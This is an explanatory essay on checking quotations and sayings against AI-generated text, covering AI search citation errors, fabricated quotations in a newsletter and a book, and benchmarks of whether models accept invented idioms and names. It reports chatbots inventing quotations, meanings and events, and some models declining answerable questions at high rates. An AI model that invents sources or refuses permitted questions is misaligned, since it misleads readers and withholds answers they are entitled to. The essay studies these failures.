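The center repeated the test on eight AI search tools in February 2025, with 1,600 queries in all. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports an overall error rate above 60 percent, ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT identified 134 of its 200 articles incorrectly and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. A broken link is easy to notice, but a reader who checks quickly may miss that a working link leads to the wrong article.

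Every passage in both tests was real, so neither shows how the tools would have handled an invented one. The broadcasters' study looked at quotations that assistants included in their own answers in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which quoted least often. In an earlier BBC test that Nieman Lab describes, 13 percent of quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The 12 percent is a share of answers and the 13 percent is a share of quotations, so comparing them doesn't show whether the assistants had improved.

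Two tests from 2026 examine parts of the process separately. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to attribute quotations without searching. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right only about a quarter of the time. The correct answers come from an existing collection of half a million quotations, some of which may be misattributed, but this could hardly explain such low scores. The models did better with more famous authors, and the researchers had balanced the list so that fame didn't favor any group.

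The researchers also gave models the quotation with its author's name and asked for the context in which it was written. The models often left the author out of their answers. This isn't a false attribution, but it leaves the reader without a named author whose work they could check.

Copying from a supplied text is much easier for current models. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, every quotation from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched exactly, Claude Opus 5 did almost as well, and 97.4 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations passed the check. The conditions were favorable because the evidence was in the text and the instructions demanded exact copies. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study on drafting education plans, GPT-5.4 quoted parents word for word only 46.9 percent of the time, or 59.4 percent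 ignoring punctuation.

The comparison is rough because the education study used ten interviews in a different language. But its instructions asked for concerns in the parents' own words without requiring exact copies, which may explain much of the gap. Even a model that can copy perfectly will tidy up what people said unless instructed not to.

### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, later ran the Irish division of the news publisher Mediahuis. By early 2026 he was the company's "Journalism and Society fellow" and wrote a newsletter. In March a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, contacted CJR about an article Vandermeersch had written on CJR's special issue "Journalism 2050". The article quoted eight academics, journalists and commentators.

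Van den Bos couldn't find the quotations anywhere else. According to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), none of the eight experts appeared in the project, although one cohosts its podcast. That cohost wrote CJR's account and describes spending many minutes looking for any time they might have said something about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI Overview pointed to someone else's speech, which quoted the cohost on another subject.

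Van den Bos then examined the newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, who said he had summarized reports with AI tools and "worked from those summaries, trusting they were accurate". He said he had wrongly attributed words to people when he should have presented them as paraphrases.

A string search would have caught these quotations before publication. Vandermeersch was writing about one issue of a magazine, so he only had to search its articles and transcripts of the podcast for each quotation. Even a search for the speakers' names would have revealed the problem. Because the project is finite, a complete search could show that the words weren't in it. It is harder to establish whether the eight people had said them elsewhere, and CJR's writer rightly qualifies the denial of the remark with "as far as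 I can tell".

Paraphrasing the quotations would not have been enough. CJR's writer rightly objects that nobody can paraphrase words that don't exist, so the only proper course was to withhold the quotations. A paraphrase might have fixed a mistake the *New York Times* made. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the newspaper printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him. Poilievre does have views on record, so if the summary was accurate, the newspaper could have printed it without quotation marks and cited the speeches or interviews behind it.

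### Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth had been out for five days when Ben Mullin, a *New York Times* reporter, called on 17 May 2026 to ask about a quotation. Two days later the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum eventually counted 26 that didn't hold up.

Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the book had five editorial rounds, more than 4,000 tracked changes and over 400 citations. He used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine the language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He and his editors caught some AI errors, such as links that didn't open and false document identifiers. He writes that the errors they missed were among those that "read cleanly".

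We should expect proofreading to miss invented quotations because, unlike a broken link, an invented quotation in good English has no visible fault. More rounds of proofreading would not have helped much, because the editors needed to compare the quotations with their sources.

Some quotations apparently went wrong during editing, when AI tools "fixed" them. A quotation could match its source in the first round of editing, and then a tool asked to improve the prose could change it in the fourth, so the quotations in the final proofs have to be checked against a saved copy of each source. An editor could also lock the quotations so that no tool can change them, but would still have to confirm that they were right to begin with.

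Mullin also asked about a remark credited to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, which Rosenbaum now says she never made. An editor who asked for the source and searched it would have found either that there was none or that it didn't contain the words. For the new edition, Rosenbaum quoted Swisher correctly and texted her to confirm the wording. Asking the speaker is a useful extra check, but people sometimes forget or regret their own remarks, so a recording or transcript is better.

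The first quotation Mullin raised was from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. A failed web search would prove little, because a real interview with an unnamed person may leave no public trace, and readers can't ask the speaker. The publisher should have asked Rosenbaum for a recording, his notes or the document he took the remark from, and left the quotation out if he had none.

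Rosenbaum's essay also quotes ChatGPT. He asked it to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply under the name "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may well be exact, but he needed a statement from OpenAI, not a chatbot's reply, as evidence of the company's position.

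## When the written record contains machine-written text

A quotation can match its source exactly and still be worthless as evidence if a language model wrote the source. Comparing quotations with their sources would have caught the errors in Vandermeersch's newsletter and Rosenbaum's book, but that check relies on the source recording something a person said or wrote, which is now less safe to assume.

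### Six quotations for one French word

This problem came up in a study of French nouns ending in *-ance*, with the word *apeurance* (roughly "afearance" in English). Poix and Shevchenko (2025) explain in *The challenge of AI-generated neology* that the word looked like a good candidate for a new coinage in general use, because several examples turned up online. They then read the examples.

| Where the word appeared | Quotation | Evidence of use |
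|---|---|---|
| A travel book on Morocco, 1930 | A remark about "eternal" *apeurance* elsewhere | Yes |
| A book of poems, 2016 | A line of verse | Yes |
| The French Wiktionary, 2013 | An anonymous sentence about a pit bull and some intruders | Probably not, since it looks like a made-up example |
| The website La langue française, 2024 | Three literary-sounding sentences, each with a named author | No, because a model wrote them and the authors don't exist |

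Someone who counted quotations would have found six. There were two real uses, 86 years apart, and the English Wiktionary's usual test requires three.

La langue française had labeled its three quotations as fictional and AI-generated, but a program that collects quotations could easily drop the label. The site's founder told Poix and Shevchenko that its list of words came from the French Wiktionary, so the site had the word only because Wiktionary did. He also said that the site had used OpenAI's models to write quotations where it had no real ones, so the words with the least evidence were the most likely to get invented quotations. The site has since removed the quotations.

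Poix and Shevchenko also asked an AI dictionary tool for an entry on "afearance", their own English rendering of the word. It supplied a pronunciation, two senses and a Middle English origin. When they accepted its offer of more detail, it added a sentence about the night before a battle, credited only to "Middle English Texts". If someone posted that entry on a vocabulary site, later searches for the word would turn up what looks like an entry from a historical dictionary.

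### Ten pages that go back to one sentence

Suppose somebody tests a search engine with an invented sentence, "Never iron a wet goose". A model explains that this is an old saying about not rushing a job. A year later, another person searches for the saying and finds ten pages. This diagram shows where each page got it, with every item indented under its source:

- The invented sentence
  - The model's explanation
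    - Page 1: a list of idioms that copies the explanation
      - Pages 2 to 5: rewritten versions of page 1 on other sites
      - Page 6: a second model's explanation, which cites page 1
        - Page 7: a blog post that quotes page 6
    - Page 8: a vocabulary quiz based on the explanation
      - Page 9: a student's notes on the quiz
      - Page 10: a newspaper column that warns a minister never to iron a wet goose

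Pages 1 to 9 define the saying or repeat a definition, so none of them counts as a use. The tenth page, the column, counts as a use if the columnist was warning the minister about a hasty bill. The ten pages then contain one use, or none if the columnist was only amused by the phrase. Even if the warning was sincere, the column is no evidence that the saying is old, because the columnist learned it from a quiz that came out this year.

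Ten independent sources are much stronger evidence that a saying is real than ten copies of one source. If a list of idioms has a one-in-ten chance of including any given fake, the chance that ten independently compiled lists all include it is one in ten billion, so finding a saying in all ten would be excellent evidence that it was real. If nine compilers copied the first list, the chance that all ten include the fake is still one in ten.

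Copying used to be fairly easy to spot because copies shared their wording. But a model can rewrite a page without keeping any of its sentences, and an editor looking for near-verbatim copies would then count each rewrite as a separate source. The editor would learn more by sorting the pages by date to find any older than the first known explanation, and by looking for sentences that apply the saying to a situation.

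### Whether a model's text can attest an expression

The argument against counting machine-written text is that nobody meant anything by it. Dictionary editors want to know what people say to each other, and a program that predicts likely words isn't trying to tell anyone anything. Linguists generally assume that a corpus contains "natural, authentic language", and Poix and Shevchenko doubt that generated text qualifies.

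However, people often publish machine-written text, and readers understand it. If a manager asks a model to draft a memo, reads the draft and sends it to the staff, the manager is using those words to tell them something, much as if an assistant had written it. Published prose has long included words that didn't come from the person named on it, and nobody expects a dictionary editor to find out which words in a novel came from the copy editor.

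This second argument seems right, but only where a person has read the words and adopted them. It doesn't apply to a website that publishes thousands of generated pages nobody has read. An adopted text is also weaker evidence than ordinary writing that an expression is in current use, because people accept words they would never choose. The memo shows that the manager accepted a phrase, and perhaps that the staff understood it, but not that any of them would say it.

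The dispute hardly matters for an occurrence claim, since a saved copy of a model's output proves that the words have appeared. It does matter for an attribution claim, because a model's statement that Twain said something is no better evidence that he said it when it appears on a web page.

No dictionary appears to have published a rule on whether machine-written text counts. The attestation conditions in Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion, as they stood in 2024, don't mention it. They would exclude the invented *apeurance* quotations as made-up examples, but are less clear about a generated novel that uses a phrase in passing. If the novel were in print, it would satisfy the archiving condition. Independent uses should come from "different people", so a strict editor could object that a model isn't a person, or that everything one model writes has the same author. A more lenient editor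 could treat whoever published the novel as its author.

A stricter rule would have a precedent on Wiktionary, where who wrote a sentence can already affect what it proves. To show that a brand name has become an ordinary word, editors can't use sources by the manufacturer, its advertisers or anyone else with an economic interest in the brand.

The OED's publisher has come closer to taking a position, though not to setting a rule about evidence. Oxford Languages' *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data* (2026) separates content that automated systems produced or heavily transformed from content that linguists, native speakers or other experts created or reviewed. It emphasizes review, quality control and traceability, and notes that a Reddit comment is human-generated but uncurated. For attestation, traceability matters most. A linguist who reviews an invented sentence can confirm that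 it is good French, but the review isn't evidence that a French speaker ever used the word.

### Words that people pick up from chatbots

If people have begun to talk like language models, separating human text from machine text would be less informative than it seems. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation.

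They first had GPT models polish texts that people had written, and noted which words became more common. *Delve* was at or near the top. They then counted how many podcast episodes contained each word every month, after removing episodes that sounded scripted. Unscripted speech is useful here because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into it. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they built a baseline from other words that ChatGPT doesn't favor and whose use had followed a similar trend before its release.

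Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing *delve* was about 44 percent above the baseline. The share rose about 30 percent in education and business podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words the models favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was clear for only 13.

The use of *delve* peaked around the middle of 2024 and later dropped below the baseline, by 15 percent in science and technology. By then people had started to recognize the word as a mark of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. *Boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase* have stayed more common than before.

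In the accompanying experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

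The experiment is better evidence of cause because the synonym each person encountered was random. But it lasted a single session, so it can't show whether anyone was still saying "mug" a week later. The podcast data cover years, but the result depends on how well the baseline predicts word use without ChatGPT.

Both halves of the study concern words that were already ordinary English, *delve* and *mug*. A podcast guest who picks up *delve* from a chatbot and says it in conversation has used the word as much as one who picked it up from a colleague. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an "independent external anchor" for models' training text. That is a problem for anyone measuring how common a word would be without AI, but much less of one for a dictionary editor who only wants to know whether people use the word.

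### If a machine's coinage catches on

Poix and Shevchenko knew of no word invented by an AI that had spread into general language by 2025, though they thought it could happen. If people began using such a word to communicate with each other, the claims of use and currency would be true, whatever its origin. A dictionary should then include the word and, if possible, where it came from.

Greg Jenner wrote the badger saying, but Google's system supplied its meaning. If English speakers adopted the saying in that sense, "this is an idiom meaning that you can't fool someone twice" would become true, partly because Google's system had published the claim before it was true. An AI system answering after that would have to state that the saying dates from 2025 to avoid repeating part of Google's mistake.

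The first use of a phrase that a language model made up could be very hard to find. The model might have produced the phrase in thousands of private conversations that nobody can search, so the earliest evidence would probably come from a person who repeated it.

Chatbots may also make it harder for editors to judge a phrase's age. Editors have relied on the fact that an expression used by unconnected people in several countries has usually been around for a while, since expressions take time to travel from speaker to speaker. Now that millions of people consult the same few chatbots, a phrase could appear in many countries within a week. Those uses could still count as independent, but they would be little evidence of the phrase's age. This is one more reason for editors to keep the waiting periods they apply to new words.

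### Evidence from before ChatGPT

The simplest remedy is to rely on text from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content treats edits made before that date as "very unlikely to be AI-generated". The qualification is sensible because language models and spam software were already producing some text by then.

With *apeurance*, the cut-off works quite well. It keeps the books of 1930 and 2016 and removes the three quotations that a model wrote. It also keeps the 2013 sentence about the pit bull. People made up examples long before machines did, so somebody still has to read each passage.

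The date also has to be the date of the words themselves. A web page can carry an old date and new text, because its owner can edit it or put a false date on it. A scan of a printed page, or a copy that a web archive saved before the cut-off, is much better evidence. The date of the scan doesn't matter, so a 1931 newspaper that a library digitizes in 2026 still counts as evidence from 1931.

Robyn Speer's wordfreq, a free tool for looking up how common a word is, in effect uses an even earlier cut-off. According to its description on ecosyste.ms, its figures are a snapshot of usage through about 2021, and Speer doesn't expect to update them. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports that the tool covers over 40 languages, draws on sources such as social media, Wikipedia, news and books, and remains available in its last version.

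Pollution wasn't the only reason Speer stopped updating wordfreq, so even a perfect filter for machine-written text would not have resolved all of Speer's objections. In the notice reprinted in Nexa's *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer writes that few people used to object to collecting a lot of text, but that most tools that do it now serve generative AI, and people are "quite rightly on the defensive". Speer didn't want to work on anything that people could confuse with generative AI or that might benefit it.

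Word counts are more vulnerable to machine text than dictionary entries are. An editor can read an entry's three quotations and throw out a bad one, but nobody can read the billions of words in a collection used for counting. Suppose people use a phrase once per million words, a model uses it 20 times per million, and the model wrote a tenth of the collection. The measured rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 per million, nearly three times the human rate.

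### Wikipedia's rules of 2026

Tools like wordfreq count words in Wikipedia, and language models learn from it, so what its editors allow affects a lot of later evidence. In March 2026 the English edition prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles. The previous rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

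Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own prose, which they must review before accepting, and to translate articles under separate guidance. Some machine-chosen wording will therefore still appear legitimately in articles. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German-language edition had already voted for a comprehensive ban.

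The guideline on presumptive removal lets editors revert another editor's existing contributions without reviewing each one. That editor must have a history of AI use, the timing and pattern of the contributions must match edits that were very likely AI-generated, and certain other conditions must be met. Anyone may restore the text, but has to check it against its sources first and take responsibility for it. As with a challenged entry on Wiktionary, the person who wants to keep the text has to do the work.

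Neither guideline lets editors decide by style alone. Some people write like chatbots, and the guideline on writing articles calls for more than stylistic signs before anyone is sanctioned. The podcast study adds to this difficulty. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* also stresses that *delve* in a scientific abstract doesn't necessarily mean that its authors used ChatGPT.

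A related problem is that detection software may wrongly flag human writing if people have picked up language models' vocabulary. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set their detectors to flag 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged over 5 percent of new English articles. That suggests at least 4 percent were machine-written, as long as people still write the way they did before.

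Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, uses a detector called Pangram only to decide which text needs a closer look. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that staff remove flagged text from articles and ask the contributor to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. If the contributor can do so, the text is allowed. The organization says it has no good way to know how much machine text Pangram misses.

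This procedure works for an encyclopedia because a claim about history can be true whoever wrote it. It is less useful for collecting evidence of how people talk, because a generated paragraph could pass every check against its sources and still contain a phrase that no person chose.

### What a cut-off date loses

A strict cut-off in November 2022 excludes every expression people have coined since then, including all of Wiktionary's current "hot words", because the known evidence for them goes back no more than two years.

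A dictionary limited to older text could also miss new meanings of old words. Yakura and colleagues found that *prompt* became more common in podcasts after 2022, as people began to talk about what they typed into chatbots. They treat this rise differently from that of *delve*, because people needed the word *prompt* for something new they were doing.

The cut-off also makes it impossible to show that an old expression is still in use. Text from 2021 can show that a saying was in use that year, but it becomes weaker evidence of present use as time passes.

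Some of the excluded evidence would be better than what remains. If a folklorist in 2026 recorded an elderly farmer repeating a proverb that nobody had written down, the recording would have a known speaker, place and date. It would be odd to reject it in favor of an anonymous web page from 2019. The cutoff date is most useful when nobody knows who wrote a text. For later text, an editor can ask for something that ties the words to a person who meant them, such as a recording of a conversation or an author who can explain how the phrase got there.

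## How to test whether a model knows what is real

In Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, a journalist tested several chatbots with one made-up idiom. One confidently supplied a meaning, one tried to explain the joke, and only one pointed out that the idiom was fake. The last answer was the best, but a chatbot that calls every idiom fake would have given it too. The journalist could have checked for this by also asking about real idioms, preferably obscure ones.

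A useful test mixes real items with invented ones, called foils. If every item is a foil, a model can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A mixed test can count both false acceptances (judging an invented item real) and false rejections (judging a real item invented).

### Testing people with invented words

In a yes/no vocabulary test, people read a list of words and mark the ones they know. This is much quicker than asking for definitions, but a dishonest or overconfident person could mark every word. Testers therefore mix in invented words.

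Psychologists use the same method to study overclaiming, the tendency to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues used a questionnaire with 120 real items and 30 foils in ten categories, such as fine arts and physical sciences. People rated each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). A group of 137 Canadian students claimed at least some familiarity with 44 percent of the real items and 25 percent of the foils.

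The researchers scored each student on how well they separated real items from foils and on how readily they claimed to know things in general. The first score was associated with IQ and the second with narcissism, which is good evidence that they measure different things. A count of accepted foils would have combined the two.

Instructions also affect how readily people claim knowledge. In a second study, students who noticed a warning that some items didn't exist claimed less knowledge than students who had no such warning. In a third, students asked to make a good impression claimed more, even though they knew some items didn't exist.

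The abstract of *Vocabulary overclaiming*, a later study of the same tendency, identifies two weaknesses of such questionnaires. The number of foils that people accept depends on how the tester chose them, because some sound more familiar. People may also claim to know real words that they don't know, so the study added an objective vocabulary test. A tester could check claims to know a saying in the same way, by asking what each accepted saying means and comparing the answer with a recorded meaning.

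At least one researcher has given an overclaiming questionnaire to a language model. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT got a perfect score the first two times, so the researcher dropped the measure. One of the foils was *choraline*, which some people accept because it sounds like *chlorine*. A perfect score on a few old foils doesn't show much, because a model may have read about the questionnaire in its training text.

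### Two models and two hundred sayings

Suppose a tester asks two models about 100 real sayings and 100 invented ones. Model A accepts 98 of the real sayings and 40 of the invented ones. Model B is more cautious and accepts 70 of the real sayings and 5 of the invented ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real sayings accepted | 98 | 70 |
| Invented sayings accepted | 40 | 5 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 158 (79%) | 165 (82.5%) |
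| *d*′ | 2.31 | 2.17 |

Model B gives more correct answers, but Model A has the higher *d*′, the measure of discrimination that Paulhus and colleagues used. *d*′ comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each saying has some degree of familiarity to the model, and that the model accepts sayings whose familiarity is above a cut-off. Real sayings are more familiar on average than invented ones, but the two groups overlap. *d*′ is the distance between the groups' average familiarity, measured in standard deviations, assuming that familiarity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

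The formula is

*d*′ = *z*(share of real items accepted) − *z*(share of foils accepted)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For Model A, *z*(0.98) is 2.054 and *z*(0.40) is −0.253, so *d*′ is 2.31. For Model B, *z*(0.70) is 0.524 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, so *d*′ is 2.17.

The ranking flips because the number of correct answers depends on both discrimination and the cut-off. With equal numbers of real and invented sayings, the best cut-off is halfway between their averages. Model A's cut-off is 0.90 standard deviations too low and Model B's is 0.56 too high, so Model A loses more correct answers. With their best cut-offs, Model A would get about 87.6 percent right and Model B about 86.1 percent.

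Model A's lead in *d*′ depends on a single answer, though. If it had accepted 97 real sayings instead of 98, its *d*′ would have been 2.13, below Model B's. A tester would need many more than 200 sayings to separate two models this close.

Neither measure accounts for how much harm each error does. In this test, Model A makes 2 false rejections and 40 false acceptances, and Model B makes 30 false rejections and 5 false acceptances. Model B does less harm overall if a false acceptance is more than 0.8 times as bad as a false rejection.

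That figure depends on how many of the sayings are real. If people ask about 1,000 sayings and 950 are real, Model A makes about 19 false rejections and 20 false acceptances, while Model B makes 285 false rejections and 2 or 3 false acceptances. Model A is now the better choice unless a false acceptance is more than about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. It might be that bad for a newspaper about to print a quotation. For a search engine, wrongly telling 285 people that a saying they had heard was invented seems worse than endorsing about 17 more fakes.

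An engineer who can move the cut-off should give more weight to *d*′. If Model A's cut-off were strict enough that it accepted only 5 percent of foils, it should still accept about 75 percent of real sayings, compared with 70 percent for Model B. Somebody choosing between two finished products can't move the cut-off and should compare the errors each product makes.

### Persian idioms under two questions

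The Persian benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues, published in January 2026, has 600 items. In 200 of them, the model reads a meaning and has to supply a real idiom or proverb. In another 200, it has to find a Persian equivalent for an English expression. The remaining 200 are foils, which the researchers made in four ways:

- They changed an important word in a real idiom.
- They reversed a real idiom's meaning. "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" became "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy."
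- They imitated the structure of proverbs, such as a contrast or a cause and its effect, without using the words of any existing one.
- They invented sayings about Persian rituals, occupations, historical figures and the like.

People wrote the first two kinds of foil, and expert annotators revised GPT-4o's drafts of the other two. The models generally had more trouble with the reversed idioms and the imitations of structure than with the other foils. This would make sense if the models rely heavily on form, as Arora's Spanish speakers seem to have done.

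The reversed idioms would be poor fake examples for testing whether a model knows which phrases people have actually used, because someone who disagrees with the original proverb could easily say the reversed version.

The researchers asked six models about each foil twice, once with "Is this fake?" and once with "Is this real?" The first two columns below show the percentage of foils each model accepted. The last two are calculated from those rates and how often the model's two verdicts agreed.

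| Model | Accepted when asked "Is this fake?" | Accepted when asked "Is this real?" | Answered "no" both times | Answered "yes" both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 4.5% | 33.5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 38% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 3.5% | 60.5% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45% | 35% | 1.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 94.5% | 72% | 23.5% | 1% |

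DeepSeek-V3 looks nearly perfect at rejecting foils when asked "Is this real?" and poor at it when asked "Is this fake?" A habit of answering "no" could produce this gap, because a program that always answered "no" would reject every foil under the first question and accept every foil under the second.

The last two columns support this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on 123 of the 200 foils, and on 121 of those it answered "no" both times, implying that the idiom was neither fake nor real. The other five models also hardly ever answered "yes" twice.

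Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a similar habit in five models. When he turned a choice between two labels into a yes/no question in English, the models chose the second label, now "no", between 31 and 203 percent more often. He had expected them to agree more often, as people tend to do in surveys. When he asked "Do you disagree…?", where "no" stands for the first label, all five models said "no" less often than their neutral answers would predict. Braun takes these answers as more evidence of a preference for "no", but they better fit a habit of disagreeing. In the Persian test, where "no" always disagrees with the question, either habit would produce "no" both times.

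Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and he used only legal texts, so his result may not apply to questions about Persian idioms. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that some current models strongly favor "yes" and others "no". The direction of the habit in the Persian test is somewhat uncertain too, because an appendix swaps the two questions' labels. If the appendix were right and the main text wrong, the habit would be answering "yes".

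A model could also reasonably answer "no" twice if the choice was badly designed. A model that didn't recognize an idiom could only answer yes or no, so it might have said "no" to mean that it couldn't confirm either description. Giving models a third option, "I don't know", would help distinguish uncertainty from a habit of answering "no".

The researchers average the two rates, which makes GPT-4.1 the best of the six, with 14.5 percent false acceptances. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a habit, since a program that always answered "no" would average 50 percent whatever it knew. If each model answers "no" from habit on some foils and judges the rest on what it knows, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 would each accept about 9 percent of the foils they judged. This is only one possible explanation of the figures, but if it is right, most of the difference between the two models might have nothing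 to do with Persian.

Asking the same questions about real idioms would have given much better evidence. The detection task contains only fake idioms, so it can't measure how often a model rejects real ones. If DeepSeek-V3 had accepted 40 percent of real idioms when asked "Is this real?" and 97 percent when asked "Is this fake?", its *d*′ would have been about 1.55 under both questions, and the whole gap between them would have come from its cut-off. The benchmark already includes 200 real Persian idioms for another task, so this would have been easy to check.

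### Recognizing, producing and judging

A model that rejects foils may still invent sayings, so testing recognition can't replace testing what the model produces. Qwen3-235B accepted only 21 percent of the foils on average, one of the best results. But when asked to translate English idioms into Persian ones, it gave a literal translation or an invented expression 94 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 62 percent of the foils, but when asked for an idiom with a given meaning, it invented one only about 15 percent of the time.

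Scoring what a model produces is harder, because somebody has to decide whether each new expression exists. Hosseini and colleagues had two native speakers label each answer as correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or invented. They then asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to do the same, with access to web search. These AI judges agreed with the human labels 58 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the task and on which model had written the answers. The two people agreed with each other 83.5 to 96 percent of the time.

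Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every answer deserves the same label. The study therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.60 between the AI judges and people, and from 0.58 to 0.87 between the two people.

GPT-4.1 matched the human labels least often on Qwen3-235B's translations, at 59 percent. A program that labeled all of these translations invented would have matched 94 percent of the time. As the judge, GPT-4.1 often classified invented idioms as real ones with the wrong meaning, which is the same kind of mistake the test was supposed to detect.

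An AI judge is more reliable if the tester already knows what is real. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also used a model to score answers about things that don't exist, but the model only had to label whether each answer treated the thing as real. Its labels matched people's about 95 percent of the time.

### Names of things that don't exist

HalluLens asks models about invented things, for example "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." The researchers created 8,000 of the invented names by mixing parts of the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked the results against a database. They used language models to make up another 1,950 names of businesses, events and product brands, and checked those with a web search. The first method is stronger because biologists keep fairly complete lists of species names, but nobody has a complete list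 of businesses.

A separate part of the benchmark uses short questions about real Wikipedia articles to measure how often a model declines to answer. This shows which models decline easily, but it doesn't quite measure false rejection, since a model may decline to say who reviewed a film even if it can confirm that the film exists.

| Model | Accepted invented names | Declined questions it should have been able to answer |
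|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 83% | 1% |

The small Llama model's 13 percent is much less impressive given its 83 percent. That model resembles Model B in the worked example, and GPT-4o resembles Model A. But caution doesn't explain all the differences between models. Claude 3 Haiku declined more of the real questions than Llama-3.1-405B did and still accepted nearly six times as many invented names, so Llama-3.1-405B was probably better at telling real names from invented ones.

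Some refusals have nothing to do with whether an item exists. Gemma models declined to discuss the invented medicines, but they decline to discuss real ones too. A test that used only invented medicine names would have given them an excellent score.

These models are from 2024, and those in the Persian test are from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a set of 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike". It doesn't include proverbs, but it compares direct questions about whether something exists with questions that take its existence for granted.

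| Model | Accepted when asked whether the term exists | Accepted when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

The two Flash models, both from 2026, did about as well as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were at least five times as likely to accept an invented term when the question presupposed that it existed. Everyone who typed a phrase and "meaning" into Google made the same presupposition. The models seem to have information that would let them question many of these terms, but they don't use it unless someone asks whether the term is real. A test that asked only "Is this a real saying?" would make a model look much safer than it is in ordinary use.

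Under this scoring, an answer that breaks an unfamiliar term into parts and guesses at its meaning counts as abstaining if it expresses enough uncertainty, so a labeled interpretation of the badger saying would pass. But when Jung and Gonen examined 64 answers that abstained, they found false or invented information in 11 of them. For example, one model responded to a question about a "Delta Air train crash" with a disclaimer that the incident wasn't widely known, followed by a description of a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

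### Choosing the foils and the real items

Invented terms and names that sound plausible often already exist. Jung and Gonen used software to generate 109,573 of them by recombining parts of existing ones. They searched for each in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded the 28 percent that already appeared there.

The collection is incomplete and ends in 2023. When the researchers checked some of the remaining foils with a web search, 4.6 percent were flagged as real. They report that removing these did not change their findings. Such a small share could hardly explain a false acceptance rate of 40 percent, but it could explain part of a 6 percent rate, because some of those acceptances may have been correct. Testers therefore have to check their foils more carefully as models improve.

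The tester should tell the model that the question is about established sayings, because a failed search is much better evidence that a saying isn't established than that nobody has ever said it.

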